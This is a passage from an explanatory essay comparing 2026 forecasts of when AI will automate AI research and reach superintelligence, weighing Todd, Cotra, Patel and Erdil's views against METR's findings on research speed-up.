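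Todd's extrapolation assumes that AI will take over the remaining work as easily as it took over the first quarter. If the last tasks are the ones that need the best judgement, AI's share of the work could level off well before 100 percent. Cotra calculates that if acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. For acceleration to keep compounding, each improvement in the models must speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

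Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind mainly because of the year's mathematical results.

This forecast depends on other fields following the path of mathematics. AI research is promising because developers can measure whether a change lowers a model's loss or raises its scores, then train models on what worked. But unlike checking a proof, testing a new training method at full scale may take weeks on expensive chips. Extending the forecast to every field also requires that models' judgement carry over to subjects without such measures, or that developers find another way to train it.

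Ege Erdil is more doubtful. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a median date of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20 percent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert. The later date makes most sense if extra thinking is a poor substitute for experiments and real-world experience, or if some kinds of judgement are hard to learn from scored tasks. METR's findings are compatible with this view, since a tenfold increase in research labour would have only doubled the pace of progress, even on the kind of task that is easiest to score.
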